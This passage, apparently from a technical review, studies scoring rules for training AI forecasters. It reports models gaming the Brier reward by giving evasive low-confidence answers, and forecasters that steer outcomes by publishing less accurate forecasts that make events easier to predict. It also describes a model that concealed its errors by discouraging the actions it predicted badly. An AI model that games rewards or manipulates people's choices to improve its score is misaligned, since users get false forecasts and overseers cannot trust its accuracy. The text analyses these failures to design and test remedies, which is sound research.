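Damani and colleagues kept the reward for correct answers because a model trained on the Brier score alone can lower its loss by giving worse answers. If p is the chance that an answer is right and the model states that chance honestly, its expected Brier loss is the entropy, p(1 − p). The score is proper for any given answer, but the model also controls p by choosing which answer to give. An answer with an even chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.25, while a nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0% has a loss of zero.

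If a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a Brier penalty, and reports its true probability p of being correct, its expected total is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer. The logarithmic score does not have this property. At p = 0.5 the expected total would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 the model would get for an answer that is certain to be wrong, reported with zero confidence.

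*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a model trained on the Brier score alone to answer open questions about future events answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. The same project used the Brier score alone for yes/no questions, where the model cannot choose which event it is scored on.

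### How rescaling the rewards causes overconfidence

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, as in the training step above, and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division keeps the updates at a steady size, but it also changes which forecast earns the highest average reward.

In the cafeteria example, the standard deviation is 0.057 after a long queue and 0.168 after a short one. Dividing by it therefore enlarges the advantages from long queues about three times as much as those from short queues. The table shows the average advantages when 70% of the queues are long.

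| Forecast | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | 0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 90% | −0.025 | 0.38 |

With the division, the model moves towards 90% and away from the truth. Short queues are rare, but a forecast of 90% incurs a large penalty when one occurs, and the division removes much of that penalty. A formula from Ye and colleagues gives the size of the distortion. It divides each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here, the model trains as if 87% of queues were long.

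The target also moves as the model learns. When a model's forecasts all lie close to some value p, the spread of the Brier rewards is proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it doesn't. Under Ye and colleagues' formula, the target's odds are then the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the true probability is 70% (odds of 7 to 3), a model that forecasts 70% moves towards 84%, then from 84% towards 93%, and so on until it reaches the highest forecast available.

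Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They used the logarithmic score as the reward, which gives the same result in the calculation with the odds. In their first experiment, a very simple model forecast yes/no outcomes in 20 categories, each with a true probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model could state any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Trained with standard GRPO, it forecast 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and 1% for every category below. Without the division, its forecasts matched the true probabilities.

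The fault shows up in a *calibration plot*, which has the forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's points lie above it on the left and below it on the right, because events with low forecasts happen more often than forecast and events with high forecasts less often. In this experiment the plot for standard GRPO has only two points. The true probabilities below one half average about 25%, and those above it about 75%, so the points are near (1%, 25%) and (99%, 75%). Each is about 0.24 vertically from the diagonal, which matches the calibration error of 0.239 that Bereket and Leskovec measured, compared with 0.002 without the division.

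Checking only whether forecasts were on the right side of 50% would not have revealed the problem, since both versions were right 75% of the time. A language model with 4 billion parameters showed the same pattern when predicting whether disturbing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while its accuracy was 67% with the division and 68% without it.

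Experiments on world events gave similar results. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of the forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division. Ye and colleagues trained with and without the division under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. The division made both scores worse but hardly affected how often the outcome forecast as most likely occurred. They traced most of the damage to the part of the Brier loss that measures calibration. Their formula implies that with three or more outcomes, the division can make forecasts too cautious instead of overconfident.

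Leaving out the division is an easy remedy, and two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, don't use it. But leaving it out may have side effects. Without the division, Turtel and colleagues' model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-response or wrote gibberish, and they had to add penalties for both.

### Rewarding only the best forecast

Selection can also distort the incentives a proper score creates. Suppose three people forecast whether tomorrow's queue will be long, the true chance is 70%, and the one with the lowest Brier loss wins a prize. If all three write 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a one-third chance of winning. If one of them writes 71%, that person wins whenever the queue is long, which is 70% of the time. Writing 71% therefore more than doubles the chance of winning, while raising the expected Brier loss by only 0.0001.

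Something similar happens if a developer samples several responses to each question and trains the model only on the best one. Of the four cafeteria forecasts, 90% has the lowest loss after a long queue and 60% has the lowest loss after a short one. The honest forecast of 70% never has the lowest loss, so the model never trains on it. Instead, it trains on forecasts with an average of 81%. Choosing between whole models by their average loss over thousands of questions is much safer, because exaggerated forecasts that reduce a model's loss on some questions increase it on others.

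### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

AI forecasters are usually compared with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which no AI had done before. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relied on statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems.

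Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. The company, which sells superforecasters' work, writes that language models have not matched these forecasters in its own projects, though it concedes the sample is small. It also cites the large leads that professional forecasters had held over AI systems at Metaculus, a forecasting website.

Those leads have since almost disappeared. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best AI systems was 20 points per question behind the professionals. Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the following season, also not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, for the first time in September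 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

On this evidence, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people on the kinds of questions used in these contests. It is unclear how much of that accuracy comes from training with proper scores. The top system on the institute's benchmark, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. These steps can all improve accuracy without further training of the models.

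### Past events cannot react to a forecast

In the forecasting experiments by Turtel and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, the events were over before the model made its forecast. The forecast could not change the outcome that the program looked up, so the response function was constant and the proper scores rewarded honest forecasts, as they do for rain. Turtel and colleagues estimated how much money their model would have made on Polymarket using recorded prices, which the imaginary bets could not affect.

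*FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on events that have not happened yet. The model makes a forecast, and the program adds the Brier reward once the outcome is known. Such a forecast could affect the outcome only if somebody read it and acted on it. A forecast used only in training is a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense.

A cafeteria assistant could therefore do well on all these tests and still be wrong once people use it. Suppose past records show a long noon queue on 70% of days, and the assistant learns to forecast 70%. Its expected Brier loss on the records is 0.21, the lowest possible, and its calibration plot is perfect. Then the cafeteria publishes the forecast, some users come at 1pm instead, and the chance of a long noon queue drops to 40%. The expected loss rises to 0.33, of which 0.09 is divergence between the forecast and the new chance of a queue. On the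 records, this divergence was zero.

To anticipate this, a model would have to estimate how likely a long queue is if the assistant publishes 70%. Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to such conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers were preparing a new benchmark to measure how much the systems had improved.

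## What a proper score rewards when the forecast changes the outcome

The entropy of tomorrow's rain does not depend on the forecast, so a forecaster can lower its expected loss only by lowering the divergence. When people act on forecast p, the outcome distribution becomes f(p), and the expected loss is

(divergence between p and f(p)) + (entropy of f(p)).

Both terms now depend on p. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence can lower its loss by making the outcome easier to predict, even if the forecast becomes less accurate.

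### A wrong forecast with a better score

Suppose an assistant publishes the chance that a petrol station will run dry today. Drivers who read a high number fill up early, which makes a shortage more likely. The true chance is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.3(p − 0.3),

so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the true chance. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 30%.

The expected Brier loss is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which simplifies to p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p). Substituting f(p) = 0.21 + 0.3p gives

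0.21 − 0.12p + 0.4p².

The slope of this curve is −0.12 + 0.8p, which is zero at p = 0.15. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is therefore 15%, half the self-fulfilling one.

| Forecast | True chance after publication | Divergence | Entropy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 25% | 28.5% | 0.001 | 0.204 | 0.205 |
| 20% | 27% | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
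| 15% | 25.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 10% | 24% | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| 0% | 21% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

The 15% forecast is *score-optimal*, meaning it has the lowest expected loss when the calculation includes its effect on the outcome. A forecaster that chooses it *steers* the outcome, which means picking a forecast partly for its effect on what happens.

Steering the outcome can reduce the expected loss because small forecast errors add very little to it. Moving the forecast from 30% to 29% lowers the entropy by about 0.0012 and raises the divergence by only 0.00005. The divergence grows with the square of the error, so lowering the forecast further eventually stops reducing the loss, but by then the forecast is 10.5 points too low. Even a forecast of 0%, for an event that then happens 21% of the time, has the same expected loss as the correct forecast.

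Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solved this case for any response of the form f(p) = c + a(p − c). Here c is the self-fulfilling forecast and a is the strength of the influence. Chan's model also has a penalty for forecasters who fail an audit. Without the penalty, the score-optimal forecast is

c + a(2c − 1)/(2 − 4a),

provided that a is below one half and the result lies between 0 and 1. With c at 30%, an influence of 0.1 leads to a forecast of 27.5% and an influence of 0.2 to one of 23.3%. From 0.375 upwards, the best forecast is 0%.

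The formula moves forecasts away from 50%, because an event with even odds is the hardest to predict. If c were 70%, the score-optimal forecast at an influence of 0.3 would be 85%. If c were 50%, the forecaster would gain nothing from a small change in either direction and would publish 50%.

The bias can also go the other way. In a cafeteria, a forecast of a long queue keeps people away, so a is negative. With a = −0.3 and c = 30%, the score-optimal forecast is about 34%, which lowers the true chance to about 29%. The forecaster overstates the chance of a long queue because doing so makes a short queue, already the more likely outcome, even more likely.

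Chan also considers elections in which a forecast of near-certain victory makes the expected winner's supporters stay at home, so extreme forecasts push the true chance towards 50%. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance when the published forecast is 50%. In Chan's model, the self-fulfilling forecast is then about 32%, and the forecast with the lowest Brier loss is about 35%. The forecaster stays closer to 50% than is accurate because a more extreme forecast would make the election less predictable. A designer who sees a bias in one direction therefore cannot correct for it without knowing how people respond.

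### Why a distance is a different objective

A statistical distance has no entropy term. In the petrol example, any statistical distance between p and f(p) is zero at 30% and positive everywhere else, so minimising it gives the correct forecast.

Geiger and colleagues define their loss as a distance for this reason. When the assistant publishes a single number, such as the expected length of a queue, they use the squared difference between that number and the mean outcome. The expected squared difference from the outcome itself would also include the outcome's variance. They explain in a footnote that this sum can be lower for a forecast that is not self-fulfilling than for one that is, which would weaken the connection between accuracy and equilibrium.

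The two objectives can still agree when a forecast influences the outcome, as long as it does not change the outcome's variance. To analyse their learning method, Geiger and colleagues use a linear model in which the forecast shifts the mean outcome but not the random variation around it. In that model, the same forecast minimises both the squared distance to the mean and the squared error against the outcome. But a yes/no event has variance f(p)(1 − f(p)), so a forecast that changes the event's probability almost always changes the variance too.

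Influence also makes it less reliable to compare two assistants by their average scores, because the entropy terms in those scores may no longer cancel. If one assistant always publishes 30% at one petrol station and another always publishes 15% at a similar station, the second has the lower average loss (0.201 against 0.210), even though only the first assistant's forecast is correct.

Geiger and colleagues had to accept this risk in their cafeteria experiment. They could see each day's queue but not the mean queue a forecast would produce, so they compared two forecasting methods by squared error against the observed queues. They conjecture that, under suitable assumptions, the method that minimizes this error approaches the method that minimizes the distance.

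A distance does not prevent steering when no forecast is self-fulfilling. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so any forecast up to 70% is too low and any forecast above 70% is too high.

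The forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss is exactly 70%. With that forecast, these patients get no extra care, 90% of them die, and the expected loss is 0.13. A forecast just above 70% would save most of them, but its expected loss would be 0.41. Minimising the distance between the forecast and the resulting death rate also selects 70%, which is 20 points off, while a forecast just above it would be 50 points off.

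### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these examples are typical, even though they use convenient response functions. Their first result is that for every strictly proper score and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function under which that forecast is the only self-fulfilling one but is not score-optimal.

The proof starts from an assistant whose forecasts are all self-fulfilling, f(p) = p, so the forecast with the lowest entropy has the lowest expected loss. The next step weakens the assistant's influence slightly, so that only one forecast remains self-fulfilling. Expected losses change only slightly, so a low-entropy forecast still has a lower expected loss than the self-fulfilling one.

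Suppose, for example, that a forecast of p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.03 + 0.9p. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 30%, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. A forecast of 0% is off by 3 percentage points, but its expected loss is only 0.03 because it lowers the event's probability from 30% to 3%.

The second result is that if a response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-fulfilling and score-optimal. For a yes/no outcome, a forecast can be both only if a small change in it leaves the entropy unchanged to first order. This happens at the top of the entropy curve, or where a small change in the forecast has no first-order effect on the outcome's probability. The self-fulfilling forecast of a random curve almost never falls at such a point.

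Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how wrong a score-optimal forecast can be. For a yes/no outcome, the bound is

|p − f(p)| ≤ (strength of influence) × (slope of the entropy curve at p) / (curvature at p),

ignoring the signs of the slope and the curvature. The slope measures how much a forecaster gains by moving the outcome, and the curvature measures how heavily the score penalises an error. In the petrol example, the influence is 0.3, the slope at 15% is 0.7 and the Brier score's curvature is 2, which gives 0.105. That is exactly the error in the table. If the influence is below 1, dividing the bound by 1 minus the influence limits the distance from the score-optimal forecast to the self-fulfilling one. Here that is 0.105/0.7 = 0.15, which is also exact.

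Under the Brier score, the error is at most half the strength of the influence. The logarithmic score does better in this example. Its curve bends more sharply as forecasts move away from 50%, so its score-optimal forecast is about 21%, and giving that forecast makes the true chance about 27%. But Chan compared the Brier and logarithmic scores numerically with the spherical score, which is also strictly proper, and included the audit penalty. When outcomes moved towards the forecast, none of the three gave the forecast closest to the truth at every probability. When extreme forecasts pushed the outcome towards 50%, the logarithmic score did worst.

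To see how large the errors are with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated events with five possible outcomes under the Brier score. For each response function, they drew five random distributions, one for each outcome. A forecast certain of the first outcome produces the first distribution, and any other forecast produces a mixture in proportion to its probabilities. They generated 1,000 such functions and dropped 52 because the search for the best forecast took more than 120 seconds. In the remaining 948 runs, they measured two distances:

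| | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the score-optimal forecast to the outcome distribution | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| From the score-optimal forecast to the self-fulfilling forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. An error of 0.100 could mean that one outcome's probability is 7 points too high and another's 7 points too low. On the same measure, the petrol forecast has an error of 0.148.

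The strength of the influence correlated only weakly with the error (0.31). The position of the self-fulfilling forecast mattered more. A bound calculated from the influence alone exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average, and also using the forecast's distance from equal probabilities reduced that excess to 0.06. The designer can calculate the tighter bound only after seeing the forecast, so it is more useful for checking a forecast than for choosing a score in advance.

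The simulation shows that sizeable errors can arise without a carefully constructed case. The figure of 0.100 is not an estimate for any real assistant, because random response functions are not a sample of how people behave.

### Why another proper score is not a general solution

The bound suggests choosing a score whose entropy curve has a small slope compared with its curvature. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this works when there are two outcomes and the designer knows an upper limit on the strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome. Some proper score then keeps the error as small as the designer likes.

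One such score comes from the curve H(p) = −e^(Kp), whose slope divided by its curvature is 1/K everywhere. With an influence of 0.3 and K = 30, the error is 0.3/30, or one percentage point. In the petrol example, the best-scoring forecast would be 31.4%, and the true chance would be 30.4%.

The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. With K = 30, the expected penalty for a given error is about 150 times as large near 67% as near 50%, and more than three million times as large near 75% as near 25%. Halving the permitted error requires doubling K, which squares these ratios. A model trained on such a score might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that paying a human expert this way could mean millions of dollars at one probability and a few cents at another. They also prove that every proper score with a small enough guaranteed error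 has the same defect, even if forecasts never come near 0% or 100%.

This remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. For any strength of influence, every proper score allows errors up to at least a certain size, which is roughly proportional to the influence when the influence is weak. Splitting a question about whether a queue will be short, medium or long into three yes/no questions does not avoid this limit if the same forecaster answers all three for a total score, because that total is itself a proper score for the three outcomes.

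Adding a penalty for extreme forecasts would also reduce steering. Earlier work on performative prediction used such penalties to bring the forecast that scores best closer to a self-fulfilling one. But the score would no longer be proper, so the assistant would give wrong forecasts even for events it can't influence, such as rain.

Even if its error were small, the forecaster could still choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts, as in the bank example. Under the exponential score, it would always prefer the highest one, regardless of the effect on the people involved.

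### Whether training produces a forecaster that steers

A score-optimal forecast matters in practice only if training finds it, and ordinary supervised training does not optimise for it. Stochastic gradient descent treats each outcome as unaffected by the forecast, so the average push from the Brier score is 2(f(p) − p). In the petrol example, this push is 0.21 upwards at a forecast of 15% and zero at 30%.

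The full slope of the expected loss has a second term for the forecast's effect on the outcome. At 15%, that term is 0.21 downwards and exactly cancels the first, which is why 15% is score-optimal. Supervised training omits the second term, so the assistant moves towards 30%. Under suitable conditions, training that holds the outcome distribution fixed in this way leads to self-fulfilling forecasts.

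In the intensive care example, no forecast is self-fulfilling, so the same training never settles. It pushes forecasts up when they are at or below the 70% threshold and down when they are above it. With small steps, these pushes balance when about 71% of forecasts are at or below the threshold, and about 70% of patients die. The forecasts then look calibrated on average, although each is far from that patient's actual risk. Mortality is lower than under the score-optimal forecast, but far above the 20% it would be with extra care.

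Reinforcement learning can restore the missing term. Oesterheld and colleagues note that policy gradients, which make better-rewarded responses more likely, optimise the whole expected score if the outcome reacts to the response. Suppose an assistant publishes 15% on some days and 30% on others. The average loss is 0.201 for 15% and 0.210 for 30%, so an algorithm that compares average rewards makes the 15% forecast more likely.

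Which forecast earns the higher reward depends heavily on which outcome the program uses to grade it. Suppose a language model trained with GRPO writes two forecasts for the same day, 15% and 30%, and the program publishes one at random and grades both on what happens. The chance of a shortage then averages 27.75%, and the expected losses are 0.217 for the 15% forecast and 0.201 for the 30% forecast. The correct forecast, 30%, has the lower expected loss because any gain in predictability benefits both forecasts and so gives neither an advantage.

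An algorithm that records the average score of each possible forecast and then publishes the one with the best average also ends up at 15%. A developer who tries many training methods on live users and keeps the one with the best accumulated score gets the same result if one of the methods has learned to steer the outcome.

Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise even if nobody trains for it:

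1. **Search.** The model compares possible forecasts by their expected score, because its developers designed it to or because it learned to.
2. **Selection.** Something other than gradient descent favours models with better scores, such as population-based training or competition between companies.
3. **Generalisation.** A model trained only on past events steers once it can influence new ones.
4. **Other training methods.** Developers build powerful models by a process that does not use gradients.

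Selection has the most direct experimental support. In *population-based training*, developers train many models in parallel and periodically replace the worst with modified copies of the best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies whether this makes learners change the data they will later face. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if it did not exist, and warns that changing the training method can reveal it.

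Krueger and colleagues' main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own past and future selves. Cooperating lowers the system's immediate reward but raises its later reward, so a learner that considers only immediate reward should never cooperate. They report that population-based training can lead to high rates of failure on their tests. This supports the idea that selection can reward an influence on the future that ordinary training ignores. But the environment is very simple, and the learners do not publish forecasts.

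Selection can reliably reward steering only when there is enough data to detect the benefit. In the petrol example, the gain is 0.009 per forecast, but losses on single forecasts vary by far more. The gain would reach twice its standard error only after averaging roughly 6,000 forecasts from each assistant. A cafeteria with one forecast a day would never collect that many in practice, but a navigation app could within hours. If the influence is 0.9, the gain is 0.18, and a few dozen forecasts are enough. Averaging over thousands of public forecasts therefore makes successful steering easier to reward.

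When a model searches for the forecast with the best score, the result depends on how it compares candidates. If it estimates the event's probability once, before searching, it reports that estimate. If it instead re-estimates the probability for each candidate, assuming that candidate is published, it arrives at the score-optimal forecast. This requires a good estimate of how people respond to forecasts, which a language model might get from reading about similar cases.

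*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* proposes running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. A model is consequence-blind if it does not act on incentives to influence its environment. The paper suggests using unfamiliar material, perhaps in an invented language, because a model may simply imitate what people write about such games. A good result on an ordinary prisoner's dilemma would therefore be weak evidence of how the model would forecast for real users.

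The concern about generalisation arises because training on past events cannot favour the rule "publish what is likely" over the rule "publish whatever minimises expected loss". Both rules produce the same forecasts for those events, and therefore the same scores. They differ only when people start to read the forecasts, and then the second rule leads to steering. This is possible but has not been observed, and Hudson's experiments do not isolate it. Other training methods are too varied to assess as a group, but an evolutionary method that keeps the best-scoring variants would raise the same problem as selection.

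Hudson tested what happens when training rewards steering. In a small simulated world, a model predicted the outcomes of eight possible actions, and a decision maker with randomly generated preferences used those predictions to choose among them. Hudson let the gradient pass through the choice, so the model learned from its own influence on which action was chosen. Its predictions became more accurate for the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all eight improved only at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's benefit stopped rising when that fall began.

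The problem was self-reinforcing. When the model predicted an action's outcome poorly, it gained by making that action look unattractive, because the decision maker would then avoid it and the error would not be revealed. Training then discouraged corrections that might have led the decision maker to choose that action. Hudson chose this set-up because it is the simplest way to produce steering, so the results are evidence about the consequences of steering, not about how often it arises.

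### How a designer can test for influence

Before choosing a training objective, a designer needs to know whether the forecasts affect the outcomes. Boeken and colleagues call a target *forecast-invariant* if its distribution stays the same whatever forecast somebody sets. The definition refers to setting forecasts because observed forecasts and outcomes can be correlated even when the forecasts have no effect. For example, a good assistant publishes high forecasts on days when it expects long queues, so high forecasts and long queues go together even if nobody reads the forecasts.

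Comparing outcomes before and after the assistant's launch is an easy but unreliable way to measure how its forecasts affect them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this effect as a shift in the data caused by deploying a model. But exams, weather or a new menu can also shift the data in the month of the launch. And when a model predicts something about its own users, they may react to the model rather than to a particular forecast. For instance, loan applicants may change the financial details that a credit model examines.

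A better test is to withhold the forecast from users on randomly chosen days, while the assistant still computes and records it. Other causes then affect the days with and without a published forecast equally on average, so a lasting difference in outcomes between them is evidence that publishing the forecast affects the outcome.

However, withholding the forecast on some days can fail to reveal its influence. Suppose the petrol station has a 30% chance of running dry both when nobody publishes a forecast and when the assistant publishes 30%. The two groups of days look the same, although a different forecast would have changed the outcome.

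To find the response function, the designer has to vary the published number at random. The true chance is 27% on days when the assistant publishes 20%, and 33% on days when it publishes 40%. Raising the forecast by 20 points therefore raises the true chance by 6 points, so the strength of the influence is 6/20, or 0.3.

The drawback is that this takes a lot of data. The designer needs about 900 days with each forecast to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 points at the usual 5% significance level. Forecasts of 0% and 60% would need only about 100 days each, but users would then plan around numbers the designer knows are wrong. A service with many similar locations can use smaller changes and still finish quickly. Recording the length of a queue, rather than only whether it was long, also gives more information per day.

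The designer should usually randomise days or locations rather than users. If users are randomised, people who see different forecasts still stand in the same queue, so the experiment cannot compare a queue with the forecast to one without it. Geiger and colleagues' web app had between 15 and 45 users a day in a cafeteria that served around 400 people, although they note that the app may also have influenced other customers. If only those users react, at most about 11% of customers can change their plans, which limits the forecast's direct effect on the queue.

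A calibration plot of the published forecasts can help the designer tell whether the forecaster exploits its influence. In the petrol example, shortages follow the steering assistant's 15% forecasts 25.5% of the time, which looks like ordinary overconfidence. If the assistant is just as overconfident about events it cannot affect, the likely cause is a fault in training, such as the rescaled rewards in standard GRPO. If it is overconfident only when users see the forecasts, it may be steering, or it may have failed to anticipate their reaction. To separate these two explanations, the designer can use the measured response function to calculate the score-optimal forecast and check whether the assistant publishes it.

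Calibration error is a poor warning sign when the forecast strongly influences the outcome. With an influence of 0.9, the score-optimal forecast of 0% was 3 percentage points from the event's true probability, an error few designers would worry about. Comparing a few dozen days with the forecast to a few dozen without it would reveal the effect, if the chance of the event returns to 30% when no forecast is given.

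## Ways to reward accuracy without rewarding influence

When published forecasts affect the outcome, a designer can still train on accuracy but has to change how the forecaster earns its score. A plain proper score rewards influence because its expected loss includes the entropy of the outcome, which a forecast can lower. One remedy removes the entropy from the loss. Others change what the forecaster predicts, how people act on the predictions, or what the forecaster competes against. Each remedy has an added requirement, such as repeated outcomes or a second forecaster.

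### Estimating the divergence

Subtracting the entropy from the expected loss leaves the divergence between the forecast p and the outcome distribution f(p). Boeken and colleagues prove that if the score is strictly proper, this divergence is zero for a self-fulfilling forecast and positive for any other. The designer does not know f(p) but can estimate the divergence from several outcomes that followed the same forecast. The estimate must be *unbiased*, meaning that it equals the true divergence on average. If a self-fulfilling forecast exists, the forecast with the lowest expected estimate is then self-fulfilling, however noisy the estimate is.

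For the Brier score, let n be the number of outcomes that followed forecast p, and r the share of them in which the event happened. The estimate is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

Suppose the assistant in the petrol example publishes 30% on ten similar days and the station runs dry on four of them. Then r is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.01 − 0.24/9 = −0.017.

The formula needs its second term because r varies by chance. Even if 30% is the true probability, the station will often run dry on more or fewer than three days in ten, and the squared gap averages 0.21/10 = 0.021. The second term has the same average, so subtracting it makes the estimate for a correct forecast average zero, with negative estimates offsetting positive ones. The estimate is negative whenever the station runs dry on two, three or four of the ten days, which happens about 70% of the time. The designer has to keep these negative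 values, because replacing them with zero would bias the estimate.

With only one outcome the formula divides by zero, and no other formula would work, because the expected value of any loss computed from one outcome is linear in the true probability q, whereas (p − q)² contains q². Two independent outcomes are enough, because the probability that the event happens both times is q². If the outcomes are y₁ and y₂, the estimate simplifies to the product of the two forecast errors,

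(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p),

which averages (q − p)². It is negative when the station runs dry on one day and not on the other.

The outcomes have to be independent. If two neighbouring stations always run dry on the same days, their forecast errors are equal, and the product of those errors is the ordinary Brier loss, which rewards the assistant for influencing the outcomes.

The outcomes also have to come from the same situation. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 10% on quiet days and 50% on busy days, regardless of the published forecast, and the two kinds of day are equally common. An assistant that publishes 30% every day is off by 20 percentage points each time, but if the designer pools all the days, the estimated divergence averages about zero because 30% is right on average. The plain Brier score favours the honest forecasts of 10% and 50%, which have an expected loss of 0.17, compared with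 0.21 for publishing 30% every day. A designer who uses the estimate therefore needs several outcomes for each combination of forecast and circumstances, which is much easier for a chain of petrol stations than for a single cafeteria.

Noise determines how much data the designer needs, but it does not change which forecast is best. The divergence is 0.011 for the 15% petrol forecast and 0 for the 30% forecast. This difference reaches twice its standard error after about 5,600 outcomes with each forecast if the designer groups outcomes in pairs, or about 300 if the designer puts all the outcomes with a given forecast into one group.

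Boeken and colleagues checked the estimator on simulated data in which an event had a 50% chance after one action and a 25% chance after another. They tested the correct forecasts and a pair that was 20 percentage points too high (70% and 45%), for which the true divergences were 0 and 0.04 respectively. They used eleven sample sizes, from 2 to 46 outcomes. The paper gives the number of simulated datasets as 10,000 in one sentence and 400 in the next. The estimator showed no bias. A simpler version without the second term was biased, but less so in larger samples. The simulations confirm the algebra, but they did not involve training a model, so they do not show how well one would learn from such noisy estimates.

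The simpler version may be good enough in practice. Its average is the divergence plus one nth of the entropy, so using ten outcomes cuts the reward for predictability to a tenth. In the petrol example, this moves the best-scoring forecast from 15% to 28.8%, close to the self-fulfilling 30%.

The designer can make a similar estimate for the energy score, which suits queue lengths, by subtracting half the average distance between pairs of observed outcomes from the average score. Suppose a queue is equally likely to have 10 or 30 people and the assistant forecasts exactly 20. The score is 10 each day. If two observed queues have the same length, the estimate is 10, and if they differ, it is 10 − 20/2 = 0. The average is 5, the true Cramér distance.

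In the bank example, all three self-fulfilling forecasts have a divergence of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by choosing 10% or 90% over the less predictable 60%. However, the loss does not favour the forecast that is best for savers. The divergence also cannot be estimated for events that happen only once, and it does not help when no forecast is self-fulfilling, as in the intensive care example.

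### Forecasts for each possible response

A *conditional forecast* gives a separate forecast for each action people could take in response. For instance, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change forecasts global temperature separately for several pollution scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues show the advantage of conditional forecasts with a simplified epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. There will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Any single forecast is then wrong, because a forecast of 50% or less guarantees many cases and a higher one guarantees few. A conditional forecast can instead give a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The policymakers choose distancing, there are few cases, and both probabilities are correct.

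Covid forecasters have also avoided the problem by forecasting only the near future. Boeken and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Germany and Poland whose forecasts covered periods too short for health measures not yet announced to have much effect.

Conditioning removes the influence when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. It fails if an alarming forecast also makes people stay at home whatever the government does, because the number of cases that would occur without distancing measures then depends on the published forecast. To address this, the forecaster could also condition on people's behaviour, for example by giving a forecast for each combination of government policy and amount of travel.

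It can also fail if something else affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose doctors give extra care to every patient whose forecast risk of dying is above 70%, and to a few others who look very ill. If the forecaster publishes low numbers, most patients who get extra care will be those who looked very ill, and a larger share of them will die. The death rate among patients who get extra care then depends on the forecasts, even though the forecasts affect patients only through the care they get.

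When neither problem arises, the outcome distribution for each action is forecast-invariant. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a designer knows only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when conditioning makes the target forecast-invariant. If the target is forecast-invariant and past data include every action, one round of training on those data with a strictly proper score gives correct forecasts.

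Conditional forecasts suit a government or a hospital better than a cafeteria with 400 independent users. Cafeteria users respond to a forecast by each choosing when to arrive, so a conditional forecast would have to give the queue for each possible pattern of arrivals. Users would learn little from this, since they already know that the queue is long if many people come at noon.

The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. The forecaster can still influence which dish the diner orders, for instance by predicting a disappointing meal so that the diner orders something cheap.

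### Misreporting the action nobody takes

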